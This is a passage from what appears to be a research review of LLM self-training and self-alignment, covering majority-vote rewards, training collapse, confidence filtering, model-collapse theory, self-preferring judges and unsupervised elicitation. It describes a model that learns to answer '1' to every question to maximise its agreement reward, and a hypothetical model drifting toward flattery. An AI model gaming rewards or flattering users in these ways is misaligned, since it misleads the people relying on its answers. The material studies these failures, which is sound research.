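More samples nearly eliminate wrong labels in the first column and make them nearly certain in the second. An average over many questions can hide this difference. With 70 questions of the first kind and 30 of the second, going from one sample to 101 reduces the expected number of wrong labels from 46 to 31 overall, but raises it from 18 to 29 among the 30 harder questions.

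Training on majority votes widens the gap between the questions a model usually gets right and those it usually gets wrong. In *Co-RL*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) prove, for a simplified version of this training, that a model moves towards always being right on a question if its accuracy there starts above 50%, and towards never being right if it starts below. If it starts at 60% on one question and 40% on another, it ends at 100% and 0%, and its average accuracy doesn't change. Final accuracy in this simplified setting equals the share of questions that start above 50%, so training raises average accuracy only if that share is larger than the model's initial average accuracy. Real training doesn't follow this pattern exactly, because all questions share the same parameters. Wang and colleagues saw a model occasionally solve problems that its first votes had got wrong, and also start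 failing some that they had got right.

Most mathematics problems have more than two possible answers, so a model that is right 40% of the time will still produce the correct label if its wrong answers are scattered, with none above 20%, say. The vote can mislabel a problem when many solutions arrive at the same wrong answer. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this happens especially on complex tasks, and that a vote discards whatever information the minority answers contain.

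The degree of agreement does not show which case applies, since a model can be unanimous and wrong. Wang and colleagues conclude that one generally cannot identify a wrong population majority without outside supervision. Their method therefore addresses only chance variation, by making smaller updates on questions where the vote is split. It matched or beat the best of three rival methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and test, but two of its 30 runs collapsed, compared with three of 30 for ordinary majority voting.

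### Rise and collapse

A model rewarded for agreement among its own answers can earn full reward by giving the same answer to every question. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) observed a model learning to do this. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of mathematics problems, with rewards based on the majority vote among 32 solutions per question, and tested it on competition problems outside those collections.

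On two of the three collections, the model trained on majority votes did about as well as the same model trained with correct answers. On DAPO, the third and hardest collection, with about 17,000 problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did with correct answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while the reward jumped. After 1,200 steps, the model answered every question with a few incoherent words and the number 1. The same thing happened on the easier MATH collection when training ran for more than two passes through the data, and a 14-billion-parameter model also collapsed on DAPO.

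Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies:

- They stopped training at the peak, which they could locate with correct answers to just 1% of the DAPO problems.
- They took all the labels from the starting model and never updated them. Training became much more stable, with about the same accuracy.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems. There was no collapse in three passes through the data, even when they used the size of the majority to decide which problems were easy.

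Fixed labels succeed here, although Yarowsky's algorithm benefited from withdrawing and changing its labels. That algorithm could use other clues in the text to revise a label, whereas here the only evidence for a new label is the vote of a model that is rewarded for agreeing with itself. Fixing the labels stops the model from learning to answer 1 to everything, but it also preserves every wrong majority in the starting model's votes.

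Training can also collapse when the reward comes from an external program rather than the model's own labels. Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on competitive programming, with a reward from a program that grades the code. The share of problems solved on the first attempt rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell close to zero by step 200. That was a single run, but shorter runs with several random seeds and two model sizes showed the same rise and fall. Penalties for moving too far from earlier parameters did not prevent the decline. A different reinforcement learning algorithm produced a better model at the end of a chain of runs, but accuracy still dropped by about 17 points from its peak within each run. Lin's explanation is that training first strengthens useful habits and then narrows the model to a few brittle ones.

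A collapse under majority voting therefore does not by itself show that the votes caused it. Shafayat and colleagues' comparison is better evidence, because the model they trained on DAPO with the same algorithm but correct answers kept improving after the model trained on majority votes had begun to fail.

### Stricter votes and negative labels

Yan and colleagues' method, SCRL, uses a confidence filter to reject weak majorities. It accepts a majority label only if at least 37.5% of the solutions support it and it leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. Otherwise, SCRL treats no answer as correct, but it can still learn from the question by penalising answers that are both rare (under 12.5% of the votes) and produced with above-average uncertainty about each next word. These are negative labels, like those that Rizve and colleagues' method gave to images.

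With 64 solutions per question, SCRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 22.8% on AIME 2025 and 86.2% on MATH-500, compared with 19.0% and 83.4% for ordinary majority voting. Its average advantage over five tests was 7.9 points, but about 6.5 of those came from Minerva, on which ordinary voting broke down during training. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, SCRL scored 4.0 points lower than ordinary voting on Minerva.

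A strict threshold removes labels that a different sample might have reversed, but it cannot correct a large majority for a wrong answer. If 40 of 64 solutions share one mistake and the other 24 are right, the wrong answer has 62.5% of the votes and a lead of 25 points, so it easily passes both tests. The negative labels could even make things worse, since a right answer that appears in only a few low-confidence solutions may be penalized.

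The best threshold also depends on how much data it leaves. In *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models*, Kulkarni (2025) had a small model look at photographs and identify product features, such as the pattern of a suitcase, with seven sampled answers per question. Accuracy was 83.0% with a threshold of 30% agreement, 85.7% with 50%, and 82.5% with 80%.

The kind of training mattered more. For those scores, Kulkarni used preference training, which makes solutions with the majority answer more likely relative to the others. Plain self-training on the majority's solutions, with the 50% threshold, reached 78.5% accuracy with 1,000 unlabelled product listings but only 66.0% with 5,000, below the starting model's 75.1%. With preference training, accuracy rose steadily from 81.6% to 85.7% over the same range. Kulkarni suspects that the small model's solutions were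 so alike that imitating them mainly reinforced its early mistakes. Preference training also uses the minority solutions, as examples to avoid, but this helps only where the majority is right.

### Evidence from a program

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich et al., 2026) supplements the majority vote with evidence from running code. A language model turns the calculations in each solution into a short Python program and runs it. If the result matches the solution's answer, that solution counts as verified and gets extra votes.

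Suppose all 64 solutions correctly set out to multiply 7 by 24 by 60, but 40 of them arrive at 10,800 and only 24 at 10,080. The program gives 10,080 every time, so only the 24 pass. If each verified solution counts as two votes, the right answer wins by 48 to 40. This method can overturn a wrong majority, which no threshold can do.

The check still needs at least some solutions with the right answer, and a program that does not repeat the mistakes in the others. If the 40 solutions had instead multiplied 24 by 60 and answered 1,440, a program that followed their calculations would confirm that wrong answer. The check is good at catching arithmetic errors but worse at catching a misunderstanding of the question, unless the model corrects it when writing the program.

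The gains over ordinary voting are modest. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024, from 48.9% to 50.9% on AMC and from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. The MATH-500 difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Within MATH-500, the method added 0.2 points on the easiest problems and 2.0 on the hardest. This fits Liao and colleagues' finding that wrong majorities become much more common as problems get harder.

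### A second view

Co-training adds evidence from another learner that makes different mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried two forms of co-training with a single model in *Co-rewarding*. In one, the model repeatedly answers a question and a paraphrase of it, and the majority answer to each serves as the label for the other. In the other, the labels come from a slowly updated teacher, which is a running average of the model's past versions.

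They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on the MATH problems and compared the results with ordinary majority voting and with correct labels.

| Source of the labels | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary majority vote | 89.8 | 79.8 | 15.8 |
| Vote on a paraphrase | 93.7 | 81.2 | 15.1 |
| Slow teacher's vote | 92.4 | 80.8 | 14.5 |
| Correct answers | 87.3 | 82.6 | 17.2 |

Zhang and colleagues also report that training was more stable. Both designs make it harder for the model to change a label and its own answers at the same time, which is the feedback that sustained the collapse on DAPO. Neither design adds much knowledge. A paraphrase can correct a confident wrong majority only when the mistake depends on the wording, and a teacher made from recent versions of the model will usually make the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues, who were comparing rival methods with their own, found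 that cross-view voting scored lower than ordinary majority voting in 23 of 30 combinations of model and test and higher in only two.

Co-RL, which cites Blum and Mitchell, uses two separate models instead. Each samples its own solutions and earns a reward for matching the other's majority answer. Yang and colleagues analyse the case with two possible answers and equal learning rates. If *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the probabilities that the two models initially answer a question correctly, both end up always right when

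$$p_A+p_B>1$$

and always wrong when the sum is below 1. A model that is right only 20% of the time can therefore recover if its partner is right more than 80% of the time. So Co-RL can correct a confident wrong majority, provided that the other model is even more confidently right. There is a price, though. A model that is right 55% of the time would have reached the right answer by its own votes, but a partner at 40% pulls both of them to the wrong one.

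In the experiments, the gains from knowledgeable partners outweighed these losses. The table gives average scores on seven tests of mathematics, programming and science for models trained only on mathematics problems. The two models in each Co-RL pair came from different families, and one of them received paraphrased questions.

| Model | Before | Own majority vote | Co-RL | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
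| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7 | 43.1 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 | 46.1 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

Training two models takes about twice the computation of training one, but Co-RL still performed better when Yang and colleagues compared it with training both models of each pair separately, each on its own votes. In one long experiment, models trained on their own votes collapsed late in training and finished about 22 points below their Co-RL counterparts on MATH-500.

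The benefit depended on how different the paired models were. At the end of training, two copies from the same family agreed on 79.8% of the questions. Agreement fell to 68.4% for models from different families, and to 60.4% when those models also saw different wordings. Across twelve runs, lower agreement went with a larger gain over ordinary voting (a correlation of 0.88). Before training, exactly one of the two models was right on 29% to 31% of the problems for pairs from different families, compared with 19% to 25% for identical models. On those problems, the model that is wrong can learn from the one that is right. When both start with the same wrong majority answer, training rewards them for keeping it.

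## A language model's own confidence as the filter

Majority voting works only when answers are short enough to match exactly, such as the number at the end of a mathematics solution. To select essays or explanations, developers need another measure of the model's confidence. Several exist, and they often select different outputs.

### Three scores for the same answer

Suppose a model answers "How many minutes are there in a week?" with "There are 10,080 minutes in a week." The simplest score is the probability of the output, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This product is very small for long outputs, so developers often average the tokens' log-probabilities instead. Both scores depend on the wording, so the bare answer "10,080" would get a different score even though it makes the same claim.

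Agreement among samples, as in majority voting, ignores the wording and counts only the final answers.

In a written self-assessment, the developer asks the model whether its own answer is right or how good it is, as with Humpback's five-point scale. The model can redo the calculation before judging, so the score may draw on reasoning absent from the original answer. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) uses a strict version to select training data. The model infers the question from the answer and compares it with the actual question, then looks for factual, arithmetic and logical errors, and then judges whether the answer is complete and correct. Each check runs several times, and a solution enters the training set only if it passes every time. This removes solutions that would have passed once by luck, but not those with a mistake the model misses every time.

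Which score works best depends on the task. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared them by keeping the 80% of answers with the highest scores. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, 36.9% of the answers kept for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model were wrong when the score was the average log-probability, and 27.1% when it was a written self-check. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the self-check lowered the share from 44.4% to 39.5%, but the total log-probability lowered it further, to 37.5%. For two other models, the self-check made the selection on TruthfulQA worse.

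### Why rescaling cannot help a filter

A filter relies mainly on discrimination (ranking right answers above wrong ones) and less on calibration (matching confidence to accuracy). The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for a score that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

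Two invented models show the difference. Each gives ten answers, of which six are right.

| Model | Confidence in each right answer | Confidence in each wrong answer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 0.5 |
| B | 99% | 97% | 1 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated but gives all ten answers the same confidence, so any threshold keeps either all of them or none. A threshold of 98% keeps exactly the six right answers from Model B, even though that model is badly overconfident.

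The standard way to correct overconfidence is to divide the model's scores by a number called the temperature. Dividing B's log-odds by 10 lowers its confidence to about 61% for right answers and 59% for wrong ones, so its average confidence matches its accuracy. The ranking doesn't change, so a threshold of 60% selects the same answers as the old threshold did. No temperature can separate A's right answers from its wrong ones, because they all have the same score. When a question has more than two options, rescaling can change the order of some answers, but it adds no evidence about which are right.

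Calibration still affects how many answers a fixed threshold keeps. A threshold of 95% would keep all ten of B's answers before rescaling and none afterwards. If a model becomes more confident in every round of self-training, a fixed threshold gradually stops filtering.

### Five rounds of training on its own answers

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, measured the two properties separately in a simple self-training loop. In each of five rounds, Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, answered the same 3,000 trivia and search questions once and then trained on its own answers for two passes. The researchers did not filter the answers or provide correct ones. After each round, they tested the model on 600 multiple-choice questions that were not in the training set.

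The starting model got 57.3% of the test questions right with an average confidence of 96.3%, so its confidence had little room to rise. Sumit and colleagues therefore calibrated the model first, using a temperature fitted on half of the test questions, and applied the same temperature to the later models. Drift is the gap between average confidence and accuracy after this calibration.

Over five rounds, accuracy hardly changed (57.3% to 56.7%) and AUROC went from 0.711 to 0.704, but confidence drifted to 4.9 percentage points above accuracy. The ranking also got worse among the most confident answers, where a strict filter would rely on it most. In the most confident fifth of the questions, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%, or from 104 to 96 right answers out of 120.

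Training a model on exact samples from itself should on average leave it unchanged, as in He and colleagues' analysis of forward translation. The loop departed from exact sampling in two ways. First, it truncated the distribution by drawing each token only from the most likely ones that together had 95% of the probability. When a single token has that much probability, the sampler always picks it. This happened at 73% of the steps in the starting model and 90% after five rounds, so truncation reinforced itself. Second, the loop trained on each answer twice. After the first pass, the model has already adapted to those answers, so they are no longer fresh samples from it.

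To separate the two effects, the researchers tracked entropy, or how undecided the model was about each token as it wrote its training answers.

| Training data and method | Entropy kept per round (%) | Final drift (points) | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers, two passes, truncated | 79.5 | +4.9 | 3 |
| The same without truncation | 85.6 | +2.6 | 1 |
| All answers, one pass, truncated | 94.4 | −1.7 | 3 |
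| All answers, one pass, no truncation | 100.3 | −7.3 | 1 |
| Random half of the answers, two passes, truncated | 88.1 | −0.3 | 3 |
| More confident half, two passes, truncated | 83.0 | +4.6 | 1 |

In the standard loop, entropy fell by 60% over four rounds. Fitting each answer twice caused most of the drop, and truncation caused the rest. Without either, entropy stayed flat, though only one run tested this. That model ended up underconfident on the multiple-choice questions, so steady entropy in its own writing did not guarantee steady calibration elsewhere.

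The last two rows test a confidence filter. Training on the more confident half of the answers made the model more overconfident than training on a random half for the same number of steps. Accuracy was about the same (56.2% and 56.4%), and so was AUROC (0.725 and 0.721). The result comes from one run with one selection rule, and Sumit and colleagues present it only as a warning. The increase in overconfidence is plausible because the filter selects the answers the model is already most sure of.

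Two changes to the training did improve discrimination: a focal loss, which gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts confidently, and training on two exact samples per question. Each raised AUROC to 0.742 but left the model underconfident, by 13.2 and 6.9 points respectively. The researchers largely corrected this without labels by choosing the temperature at which the model's average entropy on the test questions matched that of the calibrated starting model. Replacing half of the model's answers with the datasets' reference answers left it 19 points underconfident, although accuracy on its most confident fifth of answers was 88.1%.

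All the comparisons of remedies used one small model and confidence in multiple-choice options. The loop also had no outside check on quality, so the results might differ if a developer removed wrong answers in each round.

### Can self-filtering prevent degradation?

Model collapse is the gradual decline of a model trained repeatedly on its own output. The range of outputs narrows, rare content disappears, and eventually accuracy falls. Theorists have reached apparently conflicting conclusions about whether filtering prevents it.

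The most favourable result for self-filtering comes from Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*. They prove that errors grow exponentially without enough real data, but that a model can avoid collapse by filtering its outputs by its own confidence, even when all the training data are synthetic. As Sumit and colleagues describe the setting, a fixed base model scores several candidate answers to each prompt, so the scorer does not grow more confident along with the student. The result guarantees stability under certain conditions, but not improvement.

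In contrast, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, prove that filtering can cause collapse where none would have occurred. They assume that the data follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and that each round adds *n* synthetic examples to all the earlier data, including the real ones. Without a filter, the expected variance settles at this fraction of its original value:

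$$\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt n)}{\pi/\sqrt n}$$

With 200 examples per round, that is about 99%. If a filter keeps only the share of examples closest to some preferred target, the average moves to the target and the variance shrinks to zero, even though the real data stay in the training set.

The filter in this proof is a verifier with access to only part of the real data, such as a hospital that can compare synthetic records only with those of its own patients. Although this differs from filtering by the model's own confidence, a confidence filter could well have the same narrowing effect, because a model tends to be most confident about typical outputs.

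Qiao and colleagues' experiments with image generators are less clear-cut than the theorem. On CIFAR-10, they kept the generated images closest to the centre of a skewed set of real images. After ten rounds, a measure of diversity was 0.35, compared with 0.48 for random selection and 0.58 for their best method, which combines information from several parties' real images. But on two other image datasets, the same filter preserved more diversity than random selection.

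Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied whether gains last. They assume linear regression, in which a model estimates a list of numbers θ\* from noisy examples, and an outside verifier that accepts or rejects each synthetic example. The verifier's judgements centre on its own belief θ<sub>c</sub>, which may be somewhat wrong. If θ<sub>k</sub> is the model's estimate after *k* rounds, then for some ρ between 0 and 1,

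$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\theta_k-\theta_c\rVert^2\;\le\;\rho^{2k}\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_c\rVert^2+\text{noise}$$

and the noise vanishes if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. The model therefore ends up at the verifier's belief, whether or not that is the truth.

Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, and each round halves the model's distance from 11. A model that starts at 14 moves to 12.5, then 11.75, and eventually levels off near 11, with an error of about 1. A model that starts at 9 reaches the true value after one round, but then moves past it to 10.5 and 10.75 as it also approaches 11. A stricter verifier only gets the model to 11 sooner.

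Yi and colleagues saw similar curves in practice. They trained a generator of handwritten digits on 500 real images, then retrained it for 40 rounds on synthetic images approved by a verifier trained on 60,000 real ones. The images improved quickly and then levelled off, but with weaker verifiers they levelled off early or got worse. In a test on news summaries, the verifier selected the machine-written summaries that overlapped most with human ones, so its choices added a good deal of human information to the retraining.

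These results are compatible because they concern different filters and different kinds of decline. If Yi and colleagues' reasoning applies, filtering with a fixed copy of the starting model could keep later models close to it. This would prevent errors from growing unchecked but would not correct the starting model's own mistakes. The later models might still lose variety, as in Qiao and colleagues' model, or become overconfident, as in Sumit and colleagues' loop. A proof that self-filtering prevents collapse therefore does not show that it improves the model.

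### The gap between generating and verifying

For a model to improve by selecting its own outputs, it has to judge answers better than it produces them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this directly. The generation–verification gap is the accuracy of a model's answers after filtering minus their accuracy before it. For one question, let *u* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *w* be 1 if the filter keeps the answer and 0 if not. Then

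$$\text{gap}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[wu]}{\mathbb{E}[w]}-\mathbb{E}[u]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,u)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

If 60 of 100 sampled answers are right and the filter keeps 45 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones, accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, a gap of 15 points. The gap is positive only when the filter keeps a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones, so it depends on how well the filter distinguishes between answers to the same question. The filter in Sumit and colleagues' experiment had only one answer per question, so it probably selected easy questions more than good answers.

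Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers per question from pretrained models and had each model verify its own answers. On factual questions, the gap was below one point for every size of Qwen2, though their accuracy ranged from 14% to 41%. They had expected this, because recognising the right date or name takes the same knowledge as producing it.

On four-by-four Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models had a substantial gap, even though checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering added 17.0 points, nearly tripling its accuracy. The smaller models apparently could not do even this simple check reliably, and a model benefits from a task being easier to verify only if it has learned to verify it.

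On school mathematics, repeated filtering and training could improve models, but the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds for models of all sizes. The answers also became less varied. After training, the models were more likely to produce at least one right answer in a few samples per question, but less likely to do so in many samples. Song and colleagues suggest that filtering had removed rare correct answers that the models failed to identify as correct, and that the models had converged on wrong answers to some questions.

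A filter works somewhat better when it combines different kinds of checks. For the largest Qwen2, filtering by the probability of the word "Correct" gave a gap of 2.4 points, filtering by a written verdict gave 2.5, and filtering by a written score out of ten gave 2.1. Keeping only answers that passed all three checks gave 3.7. The three checks were weakly correlated, so each caught some errors the others missed.

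Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, found that training a model to solve a task did not make it correspondingly better at verifying its own solutions, but training it to verify did make it better at solving. A developer should therefore measure the gap between the model's solving and verifying abilities again after each round of training.

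### Judges that prefer their own answers

Models used as judges tend to favour their own outputs. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who wrote them. The difficulty is that a model might rank its own answer first because it really is the best. The researchers therefore kept the answer fixed and compared judges:

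$$\text{bias}=(\text{average rank from the other seven judges})-(\text{rank from the answer's own model})$$

On average, models placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, out of a possible seven. All eight models did this, from 0.32 positions for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the other judges also ranked them first overall, and its bias was 0.97, below the average. Removing the marking criteria made little difference, and telling the judges which model wrote each answer reduced the bias slightly.

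Other evidence suggests that many measurements exaggerate self-preference. A weak judge may choose its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) accounted for this by comparing judges' choices with a control baseline. Across 37,448 pairs of answers, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the baseline. Ansari and colleagues' method does not treat a model as biased just because it writes good answers, but it cannot distinguish a model's preference for its own answers from a consistent standard for good answers, which would shape both its writing and its judging.

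Models may prefer their own outputs partly because those outputs are familiar, since judges tend to rate text higher when it is more predictable to them. A written self-assessment would then partly repeat the first score, the probability of the output. Familiarity does not seem to explain all of the bias. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the bias remained among the most predictable outputs, clearly for programming tasks and barely for health questions. It was stronger where the judge recognised an output as its own.

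A model's general preference for its own work need not affect how it ranks its answers in self-training, because it wrote all of them. The preference does more harm when answers need a fixed score to pass, since too many may reach it. In Song and colleagues' tests, models most often gave their own answers ten out of ten. A preference for familiar text is more harmful, because it can lead a model to favour its habitual mistakes over its rarer correct answers.

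The bias can also distort the final evaluation. *Preference Leakage* (2025) had three models generate training data for separate students and then judge the students against each other. The judges favoured the students trained on data they had generated. Translated test sets have a similar effect in machine translation, where back-translation raised BLEU most on the half of the test set whose structure matched the training data. In both cases, a system can score well partly because its output resembles its training data.

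A biased judge is harder to correct than a biased test set. Researchers could identify which test sentences were translations and drop them, but a judge applies the same preferences to every question. Test sets are also normally kept out of training, whereas a judge that selects the training data can push the student further towards whatever it overrates with each round. Developers can change the judge while keeping the answers fixed, much as Edunov and colleagues changed the reference translations. But Ansari and colleagues' comparison with doctors' rankings is still incomplete, so each judge's bias can only be measured against the other seven models, which may share some of its mistakes.

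## Does the comparison between self-training and self-alignment hold?

The case for applying the older lessons to self-alignment rests on four premises:

1. Self-alignment trains a model on its own products, as self-training does.
2. A model cannot improve this way without information from outside.
3. People can recognise the model's errors as errors, so they can tell whether training is entrenching them.
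4. The remedies that worked for classifiers and translation systems also work for self-alignment.

All four need qualifying, and the third is the weakest.

### Written principles as human input

In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, a model criticises, revises and compares its own responses according to principles that people wrote. Dromedary, a 2023 assistant built on LLaMA, learned in a similar way from 16 general principles and a few worked examples. Arguably, these models don't learn only from their own outputs, because the principles also give them information from people.

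The objection is sound, and one experiment suggests how much a written principle can help. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a pretrained model could judge which of two poems was better, where the "better" poem was always the one containing the word "sun". The paper's method, in which the model labels the examples itself, did no better than guessing. One sentence stating the rule would presumably have been enough, since a language model can easily check whether a poem contains a word.

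Even with a written principle, the model still decides which response is more honest or less harmful, so if it misreads the principle, its errors end up in the pseudo-labels. Wen and colleagues say that people must still check whether the model interprets the principles as intended. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that Constitutional AI also used ordinary human feedback in an initial phase.

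Yarowsky's dictionary seeds are a close precedent for written principles. A dictionary definition describes a category in words and labels no examples, yet the algorithm succeeded on "sake" when seeded with definitions, after two hand-picked words had failed. A misleading word in a definition could also produce wrong labels. Written principles are therefore a form of seed data, and the first premise holds if it allows for them.

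### Abilities a model already has

The data-processing inequality supports the second premise, because it implies that a model cannot create information about the world by processing its own outputs. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept this but argue that a model may hold knowledge in a form that is hard to use. They define sharpening as training that shifts a model towards the responses it scores highest. The simplest score is the log-probability of the whole response.

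Suppose a model starts its answer with "There" 60% of the time and "Multiply" 40% of the time. After "There" it continues in one of three equally likely ways, so each of those responses has a probability of 0.2. After "Multiply" it gives the same correct solution 90% of the time, so that response has a probability of 0.36. Greedy search starts with "There" and misses the most probable response. Sampling several complete responses and keeping the most probable one will usually find it, and training on that response makes it more likely. Once its probability exceeds one half, greedy search finds it too.

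This works only if the good response is among the samples. It takes about three samples on average to see a response with probability 0.36, and a million to see one with probability one in a million. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples and scores responses needs a number of samples that grows in proportion to this average. Methods that explore deliberately can sometimes use fewer samples, but only if the model has a helpful structure.

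In their training experiments, they sampled 50 responses per question and trained on the most probable. For Phi3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, accuracy rose by 19% on MATH, 12% on a test of logical deduction and 2% on GSM8K, relative to greedy search with the original model. These figures are somewhat flattering because they come from the best point in each training run, which can't be identified without correct answers. In tests without training, some models got worse as they chose among more samples, either because their probabilities were a poor guide to correctness or because the most probable responses were just short. Sharpening leads to confirmation bias when a model's most probable answer is wrong, because it makes that answer even more likely.

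Wen and colleagues look for agreement across a whole dataset instead. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for labels that maximise

$$U=\alpha\sum_i \log P(y_i\mid x_i,\ \text{all other labelled examples})\;-\;\text{number of contradictions}$$

The first part is large when the model can predict each label from the others. Marking two different answers to one problem as correct, for example, would be a contradiction. The search starts from about eight random labels and adds or changes one at a time. It occasionally accepts a change that lowers *U*, as in the simulated annealing that Yarowsky mentioned, so the early pseudo-labels can be changed later.

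They then fine-tuned Llama models on the labels. The table gives the percentage of test examples each model judged correctly.

| Task | Correct labels | The model's own labels | GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematics solution right? | 78.1 | 77.0 | 75.1 |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 92.0 | 90.9 | 81.9 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5 | 79.7 | 77.0 |

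People scored only about 60% on the blog posts. When the task was to pick the more helpful and harmless of two responses, the model's own labels led to 68.0% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for labels from individual human annotators. The team also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons labelled this way. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code.

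In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that the missing supervision comes from pretraining, so they regard the whole pipeline as semi-supervised. They define the coherence of a set of answers as their joint log-probability. Suppose 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. Another 35% put mustard on burgers, and half of them put ketchup on chips while the other half use something else. Mustard is the more likely answer for burgers alone, but mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair, at 30% compared with 17.5% for mustard and ketchup.

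The proven lower bound on accuracy improves as the correct answers become more coherent under the pretrained model. The proof assumes some human labels, and its extension to no human labels is only a conjecture. The conjecture does fit the failure on the poems, because nothing in pretraining would lead a model to associate good poems with mentioning the sun.

The second premise is therefore true of information but misleading about performance. Blum and Mitchell's classifiers started with 12 labelled pages and no other knowledge. A pretrained model has already learned from an enormous amount of human text, so a method that draws out this knowledge can appear to improve the model from nothing. The prior knowledge is an advantage over the older systems, but the concept that is most coherent given what a model has learned may not be the one its developers intended.

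### Mistakes without an agreed label

People had labelled the test examples, so Yarowsky could tell that the algorithm had failed on "sake". Translation was harder to assess because a sentence has many good translations, and for a while BLEU scores hid much of the improvement from back-translation. With helpfulness or values, people may not agree on the right answer even after thinking about it. They may disagree, for example, about how much praise a mediocre business plan deserves.

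Imagine a model that gives feedback on such plans. At first, half of its responses are flattering. In each round it writes two responses to every plan, picks the better one and trains on it. When one is flattering and the other frank, it picks the flattering one 60% of the time. If *p* is the share of flattering responses, the next round's share is

$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\times 0.6 = p + 0.2\,p(1-p)$$

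The share rises from 50% to 55% after one round, and to 89% after ten. The model's ratings of its own work may well rise too, while its mathematics scores may stay the same. The same formula would describe a model that was gradually learning to be kind without being untruthful. Telling the two cases apart requires judging the responses themselves, and a judge that has changed along with the model is poorly suited to doing that.

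Developers can still measure some of a model's flattery by presenting the same plan twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, and comparing the praise. The difference should be small, whatever the right amount of praise is. But this test would miss a model that flatters everyone equally.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a related test of methods that use a model's own knowledge to tell right answers from wrong ones. Each mathematics problem came with one right and one wrong solution, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two. These methods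 thus seem to easily pick up on agreement with a person instead of truth.

They also mixed mathematics solutions with political claims about what ought to be done, which a method should be unsure about. If a method is equally sure about both, mathematics accounts for about half of the variation in its scores. No method without labels for the task got above 60% on this measure, though some ranked the mathematics solutions well. The experiments covered prompting methods and simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity, so they don't show that fine-tuned models behave the same way. Canavan and colleagues warn that where no correct labels exist, such failures may go unnoticed until they do serious harm.

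Social bias is easier to measure than flattery, and Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tracked it over several rounds of training in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, using a score on which higher is worse. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on human-written biographies, then repeatedly on biographies it had generated. In one version, the model generated biographies by continuing the opening of a real one, and in the other, it saw three real ones as examples.

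| Round | MMLU (%), real openings | Bias, real openings | MMLU (%), examples | Bias, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human biographies only | 42.1 | 0.509 | 42.1 | 0.509 |
| 1 | 42.0 | 0.649 | 40.6 | 0.510 |
| 3 | 35.5 | 0.829 | 29.2 | 0.791 |
| 5 | 32.1 | 1.020 | 24.6 | 0.714 |

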